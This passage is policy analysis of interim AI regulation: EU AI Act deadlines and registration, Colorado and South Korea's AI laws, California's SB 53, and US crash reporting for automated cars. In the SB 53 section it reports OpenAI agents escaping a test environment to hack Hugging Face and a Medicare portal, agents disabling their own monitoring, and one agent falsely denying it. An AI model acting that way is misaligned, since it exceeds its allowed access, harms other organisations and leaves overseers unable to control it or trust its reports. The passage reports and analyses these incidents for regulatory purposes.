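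Parliament and Council agreed with the critics in principle, and providers that rely on the filter must still register. Two law firms have described the change. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* calls the registration procedure simplified, and Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* describes the result as a reversal of earlier drafts, with less information to submit. In recital 22 of the amendment, Parliament and Council call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but they also deleted points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII, which lists the information the provider has to enter.

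Point 7 required a short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk, and point 9 required a list of the member states where the system is or has been available. The provider must still give its contact details and the system's name, intended purpose and market status, and state which of the four conditions it relies on.

An invented entry for a product called ApplySort might state that it prepares job applications for review, that its provider relies on the condition about preparatory tasks, and that it is on sale. A journalist or a trade union couldn't tell from this whether ApplySort puts applications in alphabetical order, which would be harmless, or moves those it rates as weak to the bottom of the pile, which would probably be high-risk. Point 7 would have required the provider to explain in a few sentences why it relies on the condition, for example by writing that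 the software never scores or reorders applicants. The union could then have compared the explanation with what its members see at work. Now it can only ask the company, or complain to an authority and hope that the authority requests the full assessment.

The loss of point 9 matters more to the authorities. An inspector in Portugal who wants to check all filtered hiring products in the country can't sort the entries by country and has to contact the providers. But there is a fair case for dropping this item, which was also the more burdensome of the two. A company that sells software online would have had to update its list with every new market, and for many products the list would have included every member state.

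The case for dropping point 7 is much weaker. The provider must write a full assessment anyway, so the summary would have taken perhaps an hour. Removing the summary also removes much of the benefit that the data protection authorities had defended, since buyers and the public can now see which condition a provider relies on but not its reasons.

The Commission's slides give no separate figure for the savings from ending registration, as the Commission proposed. They refer governments to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the analysis behind its savings estimate for the whole proposal. The final change must save less than ending registration would have, because providers still have to open an account, fill in most of the form and keep it up to date.

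These rules have no practical effect yet, because Article 6(3) and the duty to document the assessment are both in the postponed Section 1. A company that launched ApplySort in autumn 2026 therefore did not have to register it or record why it considered the product harmless. The company may never have to register it, because registration is required before a product goes on the market, and ApplySort will already be on the market when the duty takes effect.

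### Serious incidents

Article 73 sets different time limits for different kinds of harm.

| What happened | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, harming people in several EU countries | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

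The deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of it. Within that limit, the provider must report as soon as it finds a causal link to its system or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete first report and fill in the rest later.

The provider must then investigate, but it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is important for preserving evidence, because a company that discovers bias in its ranking tool will want to fix it immediately and could otherwise overwrite the faulty version before anyone outside the company had seen it.

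In Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act, the definition of a serious incident covers harm that a system leads to "directly or indirectly". A provider therefore can't avoid reporting just because a recruiter made the final decision after reading a biased ranking. Noticing a discriminatory rejection is still the harder problem, since it requires comparing results for different groups.

Post-market monitoring is supposed to supply that comparison. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data, partly from deployers, on a system's performance throughout its life. The 2024 Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Commission proposed replacing it with guidance, telling the Council group that companies had called strongly for flexibility. Parliament and Council agreed to guidance with a voluntary template. Flexibility is reasonable when the same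 article covers exam software and border checks, but an authority may be unable to compare two similar hiring tools because their providers measured different things.

The employer is the other likely source of a warning, since it sees who gets hired. But its duty to inform the provider and the authority of a serious incident is in Article 26, in the postponed Section 3. So even if Article 73 had applied in full since August 2026, the provider would have had to report incidents, but the employer would have had no duty under the Act to tell the provider about them. The monitoring plan has a similar problem because it is part of the technical documentation required by Section 2, which is also postponed.

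The amendment also changed where some reports will go. A provider will usually report to the AI Office in Brussels if it makes both a general-purpose model and the high-risk system built on it, or if its system is part of a very large online platform. The AI Office must pass the information on to the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. Receiving these reports should help the AI Office see when one company's systems cause similar trouble in several countries. A small firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model reports instead to the authority of the country where the incident happened.

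Penalties will also depend on who receives the incident report. The Act's list of fines doesn't include Article 73, so each member state decides what happens to a provider that fails to report an incident. But the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for breaking any provision that applies to them.

The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on incident reporting by 2 August 2025. It released a draft and a reporting template in September 2025 and collected comments until November. It does not appear to have issued a final version. The delay matters less while no system is high-risk, but providers that want to train staff and write contracts before December 2027 will need the final text well before then.

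### The most capable general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a similar duty since August 2025, when the other duties for general-purpose models also began to apply. Parliament and Council did not postpone it. Article 55 covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information, along with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office "without undue delay".

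The classification problem doesn't arise here, because the rules that identify these models are in the same chapter as the duty and took effect on the same day. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, whereas a hiring tool sold before the cut-off may stay exempt permanently.

The comparison with general-purpose models weakens the argument that incident reporting for high-risk systems had to wait for technical standards. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. Instead, the Commission points companies to a code of practice, which does not give those that follow it the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. The code sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A company that signs it promises a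 first report within two days of becoming aware that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of the model, ten days for a death, and 15 days for most other serious harm. These limits closely resemble those in Article 73. Companies could evidently work with them before any standard existed, although the largest models have few providers, and these have more legal staff than a start-up selling recruitment software.

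Article 55 will give little help to a rejected job applicant. The developer of a language model rarely sees which applicants an employer turned down using a tool built on that model, so the developer may never learn of the incident. If several recruitment companies complained to the developer about the same bias, the AI Office might hear of the problem before December 2027. Under Article 55, the report would come from the developer, not from the firms that sell the tools. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish these reports.

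### Logs

The delay covers every article on logging. Article 12, which requires high-risk systems to be capable of recording events automatically, is in Section 2. Article 19, which requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6), which requires the same of deployers, are in Section 3. Both require logs to be kept for at least six months unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. For hiring tools, all three requirements begin to apply in December 2027, and until then the high-risk rules don't require anyone to keep logs.

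Many systems will keep some logs anyway, since developers need them to find faults and customers want to know what they are paying for. Banks may keep more than most, because financial services law already requires extensive records. But a company that logs for its own purposes chooses what to record and when to delete it, so it may keep error messages for a year and applicants' scores for only a week.

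Data protection law adds some pressure to delete logs. Companies may keep personal data only for as long as they need it, and a log of job applications is full of personal data. A legal duty to retain logs for six months would give an employer a clear reason to keep them. Without that duty, a cautious employer may decide that early deletion is safer, and an investigator will later have no grounds under the AI Act to object.

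The lost evidence would have been useful beyond individual complaints. An equality body would need every applicant's score to find discrimination that no single case reveals. An employer's ordinary files may show who was hired, but they are less likely to show how the software ranked the other applicants.

Logs from before December 2027 would also have helped lawmakers judge the Act's effects. If hiring tools reject fewer qualified older applicants in 2029 than in 2027, the new requirements may be the reason. Without complete records from 2027, researchers will have to rely on companies that happened to keep them. Those companies are probably more careful than the rest, so their records would make the tools of 2027 look better than they were.

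Part of the gap will remain after December 2027. As long as a tool stays exempt under the cut-off rule, it doesn't have to meet Article 12, and employers that use it don't have to follow Article 26(6). Two employers could face the same kind of discrimination claim in 2029, when only one of them had a duty under the Act to keep the logs.

The AI Office's power to order companies to retain data won't help much in the meantime. The office can issue such an order only to assess compliance with the Act, and the high-risk duties don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027. Until then, it would have to connect the order to a rule that already applies, such as a prohibition or a transparency duty. It also can't use this power against the many firms that build hiring tools on other companies' models, because national authorities supervise those firms.

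Lawmakers had a reasonable argument for delaying Article 12, because it can require a redesign. The argument is weaker for Article 26(6), which covers only logs that the system already generates and the deployer controls. An employer could have met that duty in August 2026 by changing a deletion setting, paying for some storage and setting rules on who may open the files. Parliament and Council would have had to keep the classification rule in force for this purpose too, but employers would not have had to wait for a technical standard.

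## Three other AI laws: Colorado, South Korea and California

The EU kept the start dates for registration and incident reporting but postponed the definition that gives them effect. Colorado postponed everything, including notices and reports, and then dropped the most demanding duties before anyone had to meet them. South Korea let its whole law start on time but suspended most enforcement. California's governor vetoed a bill with demanding safety duties, and the legislature then passed one that mainly requires the largest AI developers to publish and report information. California's law had an early test in 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into other organisations' computer systems.

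### Colorado's two postponements

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, was the first in the United States to regulate AI in important decisions about jobs, health care, education and housing, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), lists the duties that were to begin on 1 February 2026. Developers and deployers were to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment resulting from the use of an AI system. Deployers were also to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact and review each system every year.

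The act also contained lighter duties. An employer would have had to tell applicants about its hiring tool and summarise on its website which types of high-risk systems it used. Developers would have had to publish similar summaries of the systems they sold. Both would have had to tell the state attorney general within 90 days of finding out that a system had discriminated. The website statements would have worked as a rough register, and the 90-day reports as a slow form of incident reporting.

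In 2025 Colorado lawmakers moved the start of the state's AI law to 30 June 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) is officially described as a measure "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems", but it does little except replace one date with another. It delays the risk management programme, the notices, the website statements, the 90-day reports, the attorney general's power to demand documents, and even the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine. Lawmakers could have kept the old date for most of the lighter duties.

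A lawsuit then made the new date uncertain too. The AI company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and the US government joined the case on xAI's side. Attorney General Philip Weiser agreed not to enforce the act while the case was pending, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) of 27 April made his agreement binding. The order bars him from enforcing the 2024 act or any replacement that the legislature passed in the same session. It counts opening an investigation as enforcement.

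On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a law firm's summary, concludes that the 2024 act "will not take effect". But the new act repeals the old duties only from 1 January 2027, so the old text remained in the statute for the second half of 2026 with a start date that had passed. A company that read only the statute in July could have concluded that it owed the state an impact assessment.

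In practice, Colorado's 2024 AI act imposed no duties, because only the attorney general could enforce it and a court order stopped him. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for privacy professionals, describes the act as "never implemented". Laws against discrimination still applied to employers and lenders that used AI, but the state collected no reports about the systems and required no notices to the people they affected.

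### What Colorado kept

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) drops the general duty of care and most of the internal checks. It keeps the notices and some rights for people who receive an unfavorable decision.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk management programme, impact assessment, annual review | Deployers | Dropped |
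| Public statement about systems sold or used | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Report to the attorney general after discovering discrimination | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Notice that AI will influence a decision | Deployers | Kept; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Deployers | Kept, within 30 days |
| Human review of an adverse decision | If technically feasible | Kept, if commercially reasonable |
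| Documentation for deployers | Developers | Kept |
| Records that show compliance | Linked to impact assessments | Three years, for developers and deployers |

Lawmakers therefore removed two light duties along with the heavy ones, and those two would have given the attorney general the most information. Without the website statements, he has no easy way to see which companies use such systems. He will learn about a discriminatory hiring tool mainly from people who complain, because lawmakers also dropped the 90-day reports.

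Suppose an employer in Denver rejects an applicant in February 2027 after a tool has ranked her CV. Colorado's law gives the employer 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how she can ask for its name, version number and developer. If ten applicants to different employers complain, the attorney general can check whether the same version ranked all of them. An applicant in the EU has no comparable right under the AI Act until December 2027, and may never have one if the tool is exempt.

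The act also requires records to be kept for much longer than the EU's six months. It covers only the records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance, which may include version identifiers and lists of changes. It doesn't mention applicants' scores. An investigator in 2029 could probably establish which version of a system an employer used in 2027, but might not find out how the system ranked applicants.

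Colorado also avoided the EU's cut-off problem. The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, whatever the age of the software, so it covers decisions made with a tool that went on sale in 2024. This is easier to justify in a law that mostly requires notices and records, because nobody has to redesign an old product to comply. The human review rule is a substantive obligation, but it also applies to old tools, and an employer can meet it by giving a trained person the authority and information to overrule the software.

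Some sectors are exempt from most of the act. Hospitals and other health-care organisations only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, though they must disclose more when software decides on financial assistance. The ordinary rules still apply when they hire staff.

Enforcement will probably be light. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks it can be corrected, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. That rule expires in 2030. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the department would need another 0.4 of a full-time post.

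Companies still consider the timetable too tight. The department published draft rules on 6 October 2026, less than three months before the duties begin, and promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reasonably objected that this promise does not bind the attorney general and that businesses cannot rely on it when planning. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules or, failing that, staged dates that start with human review. Starting with human review would reverse the usual order of an interim safeguard, and few applicants would ask for a review if the notices came later.

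The court order could matter more than the promise. It gives xAI 28 days after the adoption of final rules to request an injunction, and it protects companies for any violation committed up to 14 days after the court rules on that request. If the court ruled in April 2027, for example, the attorney general could never pursue an employer for sending no notices in January, unless someone had the order changed first. This is a larger concession than a delay in fines because it covers past violations permanently and prevents him from even asking questions in the meantime. Careful employers will presumably keep the three-year records anyway, but he will be unable to check on the others.

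### South Korea: duties without inspections

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026 along with a decree that fills in the details. Some commenters on the draft decree wanted the duties themselves suspended. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the Ministry of Science and ICT refused but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary suspension of fines.

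The duties therefore bind companies already, including the substantive ones. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, describes four groups:

- **Notice.** Companies must tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, the Korean counterpart of high-risk AI. Ynetnews' *South Korea launches landmark laws to regulate AI* mentions credit evaluation and loan screening among the fields the rules cover.
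- **Labelling.** Companies may have to disclose that AI generated an output, especially images, video or sound that people could mistake for real. A notice on the screen can be enough inside a chatbot or game, but content that users can download or share needs a clearer label.
- **High-impact AI.** Operators must prepare risk management plans, ways of explaining results, safeguards for users, human oversight, documentation and records.
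- **Large models.** Developers may have to identify, assess and reduce risks if training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the model meets other criteria, such as using state-of-the-art technology. The computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Large foreign companies without an office in South Korea may also have to appoint a local representative, for example if they average a million daily Korean users. The representative gives the ministry someone to contact, which is part of what registration achieves in the EU.

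*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the law made South Korea the first country to set formal safety requirements for the most capable models. But the ministry will mostly not check whether companies meet them, because it is generally deferring both fines and fact-finding investigations for at least the first year. The International Trade Administration describes an exception for serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* also lists "national damage". According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the grace period also covers corrective orders, which the ministry can use to make a company change its conduct.

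The suspended fines are probably the least important part of this. Ynetnews puts the maximum fine for failing to label generative AI at 30 million won, or about $20,400, which would not trouble a large company. An investigation or a corrective order would be a stronger reason to comply. IAPP's *South Korea’s AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

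That description fits companies that comply only under pressure. A bank that intends to follow the law still has to write its risk plan now. When the grace period ends, the ministry can in principle ask for documents going back to January 2026, whereas the EU's high-risk rules require no documents from 2026.

The ministry can use the exception for serious harm only if it learns about the harm. A loan-screening tool that rejects women more often than equally qualified men might count as a human rights violation, in which case the ministry could investigate now. But no single applicant would see the pattern, and the International Trade Administration's guide mentions neither a public register nor a deadline for reporting harm to the ministry. South Korea could have suspended fines and still asked companies to send the ministry short reports of serious incidents.

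The lack of inspections also makes compliance difficult to measure. The ministry offers guidelines and a help desk, which the Korea Software Industry Association runs. The ministry may learn from help desk questions which rules companies find confusing, but the questions come mostly from companies trying to comply. Anyone can download an image and look for a label, but the ministry would normally have to investigate to learn whether a lender has a working system of human oversight.

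South Korea had a reasonable case for a grace period. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, a think tank's analysis, judges that the government's preparations in 2025 were insufficient despite having nearly 13 months. South Korea therefore faced much the same problem as the EU, with public authorities running late and companies wanting more time, but chose to start the duties anyway. The weakness of its choice is that the grace period lasts "at least a year" with no fixed end, so companies can delay the expensive work in the hope of an extension.

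### California's move from safety duties to disclosure

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety duties directly on the developers of the largest models. For example, it would have required them to be able to shut a model down and barred them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, whose report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* calls the resulting bill, SB 53, the "weaker sequel". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes.

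California has set no date for heavier duties, so SB 53 isn't strictly an interim safeguard. But its supporters defend it in similar terms. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents it as a way to build the evidence that future regulation will need.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier" models, which took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, counting any later modifications by the developer. Anyone who trains such a model must publish a short report with each release and report critical safety incidents. A developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Large developers must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the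 risks from their internal use of their models.

The framework is the closest SB 53 comes to a substantive obligation. The law lists the topics the framework must cover, including how the developer handles a model that gets around oversight inside the company, but leaves the developer to decide how strict to be. The developer must comply with the framework once it is published and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If the developer blacks out parts of a published document, it must keep the full version for five years, so an authority that later gets access can compare the two.

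A "critical safety incident" is any one of four things:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

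A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

The developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report needs only the incident's date, a description, the reason it qualifies, and whether it arose from internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents.

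California's 15-day limit matches the EU's, but its threshold is much higher. Serious harm to one person is enough in the EU, while most of California's definitions require either an injury with a specific cause or damage on the scale of a disaster.

### OpenAI's 2026 incidents under SB 53

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the company called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it appears, to learn how the test was scored.

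A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government learned of the breach only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

OpenAI is far above the revenue threshold, and its leading models are almost certainly above the computing threshold, but it may not have had to report either breach. Neither breach is known to have injured anyone, which rules out the two categories that require death or injury. The Hugging Face attack was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is conduct the law associates with catastrophe, but nothing suggests it caused damage anywhere near $1 billion.

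The remaining possible ground for a duty to report is deception. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, so California could reasonably argue that the exception for tests designed to provoke deception doesn't apply. OpenAI could reasonably answer that escaping from a test environment is not in itself deception, or that an attack with limited damage does not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The case for a duty to report the Medicare breach looks even weaker, unless the agent also deceived OpenAI.

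A third group of incidents fits the category better. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such cases, in which the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. This happened during ordinary work rather than a test, and the false denial is plainly deceptive if the agent made it to avoid control. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, though it had no satisfying explanation. If the company believes the behaviour was benign, it can also conclude that the catastrophic risk has not materially increased and that no report is due.

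The developer is thus the first to judge the most difficult part of the definition, when it may not yet understand what happened. Legislators could avoid this by defining incidents by observable events, as US regulators do for crashes of automated cars. "An agent gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system" would cover both breaches without requiring anyone to estimate the risk of a catastrophe.

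Outsiders also can't easily tell whether OpenAI reported any of this to California, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a report may describe weaknesses that the developer hasn't fixed yet. But it means the public can't distinguish a company that reported promptly from one that decided its incident didn't qualify.

Even a report on the Medicare breach would not necessarily have reached the people who needed it. The 15-day report goes to a Californian agency, and SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered. The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident. A government that wants to learn quickly about intrusions into its own systems needs a law that requires developers to notify the victim as well as their home authority.

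### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta began investigating after the Hugging Face attack, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's security practices.

Boone describes two main grounds for the suit. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards, endangering critical infrastructure and the public, which he says makes the company a "public nuisance" under state law. He also alleges that its safety promises were deceptive. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to its stronger safeguards and the technical and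 independent reports it has published.

Neither ground depends on whether the attack was a critical safety incident. The deception claim overlaps with SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and a court could compare the commitments in the company's published framework with what the company did. The nuisance claim goes further than SB 53, which does not prescribe particular safeguards. Bonta is in effect asking a judge to impose, after the attack, some of what a law like SB 1047 would have required in advance. A court can do this for one company, but it may take years, and other developers will have to guess which of their own practices a court would find unlawful.

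Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI. Bonta cites its disclosure about agents that disabled monitoring and a later research report that found more capable models are harder to supervise. This supports the argument that disclosure makes later enforcement possible, but it also gives developers a reason to publish less when they have a choice, as OpenAI may well have had here. A broader reporting duty would weaken that incentive, because a company would have to break the law to reduce its legal risk by staying silent.

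Preserving evidence also depended on early disclosure. SB 53 has no general requirement that developers keep incident logs. In early August, about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told the company to preserve all materials related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The Australian government could not have sent a similar letter about the Medicare portal until September, by which time any logs OpenAI deleted after 60 days would have been gone.

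## Crash reports for automated cars in the United States

Carmakers in the United States must meet federal standards for brakes, lights and other equipment, but no federal safety standard defines how well automated driving software must drive. Since June 2021, the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has instead required companies to report crashes. Although there was no standard to postpone, NHTSA is in much the same position as an authority during a postponement, because it receives reports of harm from a technology that has no detailed safety rules of its own.

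### An order under existing powers

NHTSA could require crash reports without a new law because the Safety Act, the main federal statute on vehicle safety, already let it order "any person to file reports or answers to specific questions". The Act also obliged companies to recall vehicles with dangerous defects. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) treats driving software as motor vehicle equipment, which brings it under both provisions. According to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), the agency served the order on 108 companies on 29 June 2021, including software and ride-hailing firms as well as carmakers. The White House budget office, which has to approve federal data collection, gave emergency approval the next day (NHTSA, 2021). Companies had to report every qualifying crash they heard about ten days or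 more after receiving the order.

The order covers two classes of system. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. Level 2 driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver must keep watching the road.

A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so handing back control at the last moment doesn't exempt a company from reporting. In 2021, companies had one day to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or the crash involved a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". They had to send an update on the tenth day. Companies reported all other crashes of automated driving systems monthly.

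Companies must report a crash even if they have only heard it alleged, for example in a news story or a lawsuit, and they don't have to decide whether the software was at fault. This is much easier to apply than California's SB 53, under which an AI developer may first have to judge whether the risk of a catastrophe has increased. A company that reported late, incompletely or untruthfully risked a penalty of up to $22,992 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $115 million for a related series of violations.

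### From one day to five

NHTSA changed little of substance when it first amended the order in August 2021. The second amendment, in 2023, made some changes the industry had asked for, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023). Some people expected NHTSA to repeal the order after the change of administration in 2025, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, but the agency only relaxed it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and still applies.

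| | Original order, 2021 | Third amendment, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First report of a serious crash | 1 day | 5 days |
| Fixed update on the tenth day | Yes | No, only monthly updates if there is new information |
| Towing as a trigger for a fast report | Both classes | Automated driving systems only |
| Pedestrians, cyclists and others | Any involvement | Only if a vehicle strikes them |
| Minor crashes of automated driving systems | All, monthly | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car struck something |
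| Months without a crash | Company must confirm this | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | Usually one reports |
| Maximum penalty per violation per day | $22,992 | $27,874 |

NHTSA lost little by dropping duplicate reports. The monthly confirmations had some use, because a company that had to state it had no crashes couldn't later say it had overlooked the form. The longer deadline probably matters little for investigations that take months or years, but four extra days can matter if investigators need to secure the crash scene or the car's data.

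The change to the towing rule is a larger loss. If a driver using Level 2 assistance slides off a wet road, walks away unhurt and calls a tow truck, the carmaker no longer has to report the crash unless an airbag deployed. Crashes on slippery roads were one of the main patterns in the Tesla investigation.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives no running total and refers only to "thousands" since 2021. The agency expects about 9,100 new reports a year, 3,704 about Level 2 systems and 5,425 about automated driving systems. The order currently names 106 companies.

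### The investigation of Tesla's Autopilot

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot on 13 August 2021 because of eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes, according to its *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). The order, issued about six weeks earlier, wasn't the reason, and the agency had already asked Tesla for information in April 2021. NHTSA later added six crashes to the list and removed one. Two of the additions came from Tesla's answer to the April request, and one, a 2020 collision with a police vehicle, was reported under the order in March 2022.

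The order mainly gave NHTSA more crashes to review. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly on. NHTSA gathered 510 of them through the order between August 2022 and August 2023. It studied the other 446, which happened between 2018 and August 2022, in more detail, using onboard video, data logs and crash recorders.

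About half of the 956 crashes turned out to be irrelevant or impossible to assess. Of the 467 that remained, 216 came from the batch gathered through the order. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, sorts the 467 into three patterns:

- In 211 crashes the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
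- In 145 crashes the car left the road where grip was poor, for example on wet roads.
- In 111 crashes the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

Thirteen of the crashes were fatal, and 14 people died. NHTSA would have found far fewer crashes through its older channels. Vehicle owners' complaints covered only 12 of the 467, while reports under the order and media reports, which NHTSA groups together, covered 421. The categories overlap, and NHTSA doesn't say how many of the 421 were known only from the press.

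Investigators explained the crashes mostly from other evidence. For 109 of the frontal crashes in the detailed batch, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard, and in 59 of them it was at least five seconds. A short report doesn't contain that information, so investigators needed each car's video or data. They also questioned twelve other carmakers and tested cars, and concluded that Tesla was an outlier because it combined weak checks on the driver's attention with a system that drivers could use very freely.

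For the 510 crashes reported under the order, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts and had video and logs for only some of the crashes. It still reached similar conclusions. Short reports seem good enough to show that a known problem is continuing, but they would have been a poor basis for finding its cause.

On 12 December 2023, after talks with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to improve driver warnings. NHTSA could press for the recall without a standard for driving software because the Safety Act's rules on defects also cover cars already on the road. The AI Act's cut-off rule, by contrast, would probably prevent a similar recall of an exempt hiring tool.

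When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another to check whether Tesla's recall remedy worked. NHTSA was concerned that drivers had to find one of the new safeguards in a menu and switch it on, and could switch it off again, even while driving. Because no standard specifies in advance what counts as adequate driver monitoring, the agency has to assess each remedy separately, after crashes have happened.

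A newer investigation depends more clearly on the order. It examines whether Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver assistance system, detects when glare or airborne matter such as dust blinds its cameras. When NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage, it listed seven crashes, all by their report numbers under the order.

### What Cruise left out

Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The software didn't detect that she was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

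According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, a press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise employees summarised the crash for NHTSA in a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but technical problems kept the crucial part from playing. Cruise's written report that afternoon also left out the dragging, although the company gave NHTSA the full video the same day.

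The ten-day report on 11 October also omitted the dragging. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its settlement with Cruise, the company first described the dragging in a report on 3 November.

So NHTSA had the evidence almost at once, but from the video rather than the report. State regulators were also faster than the federal reporting system. Newsday reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked Cruise's licence and that the company then suspended driverless operations nationwide. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars about a month after the crash.

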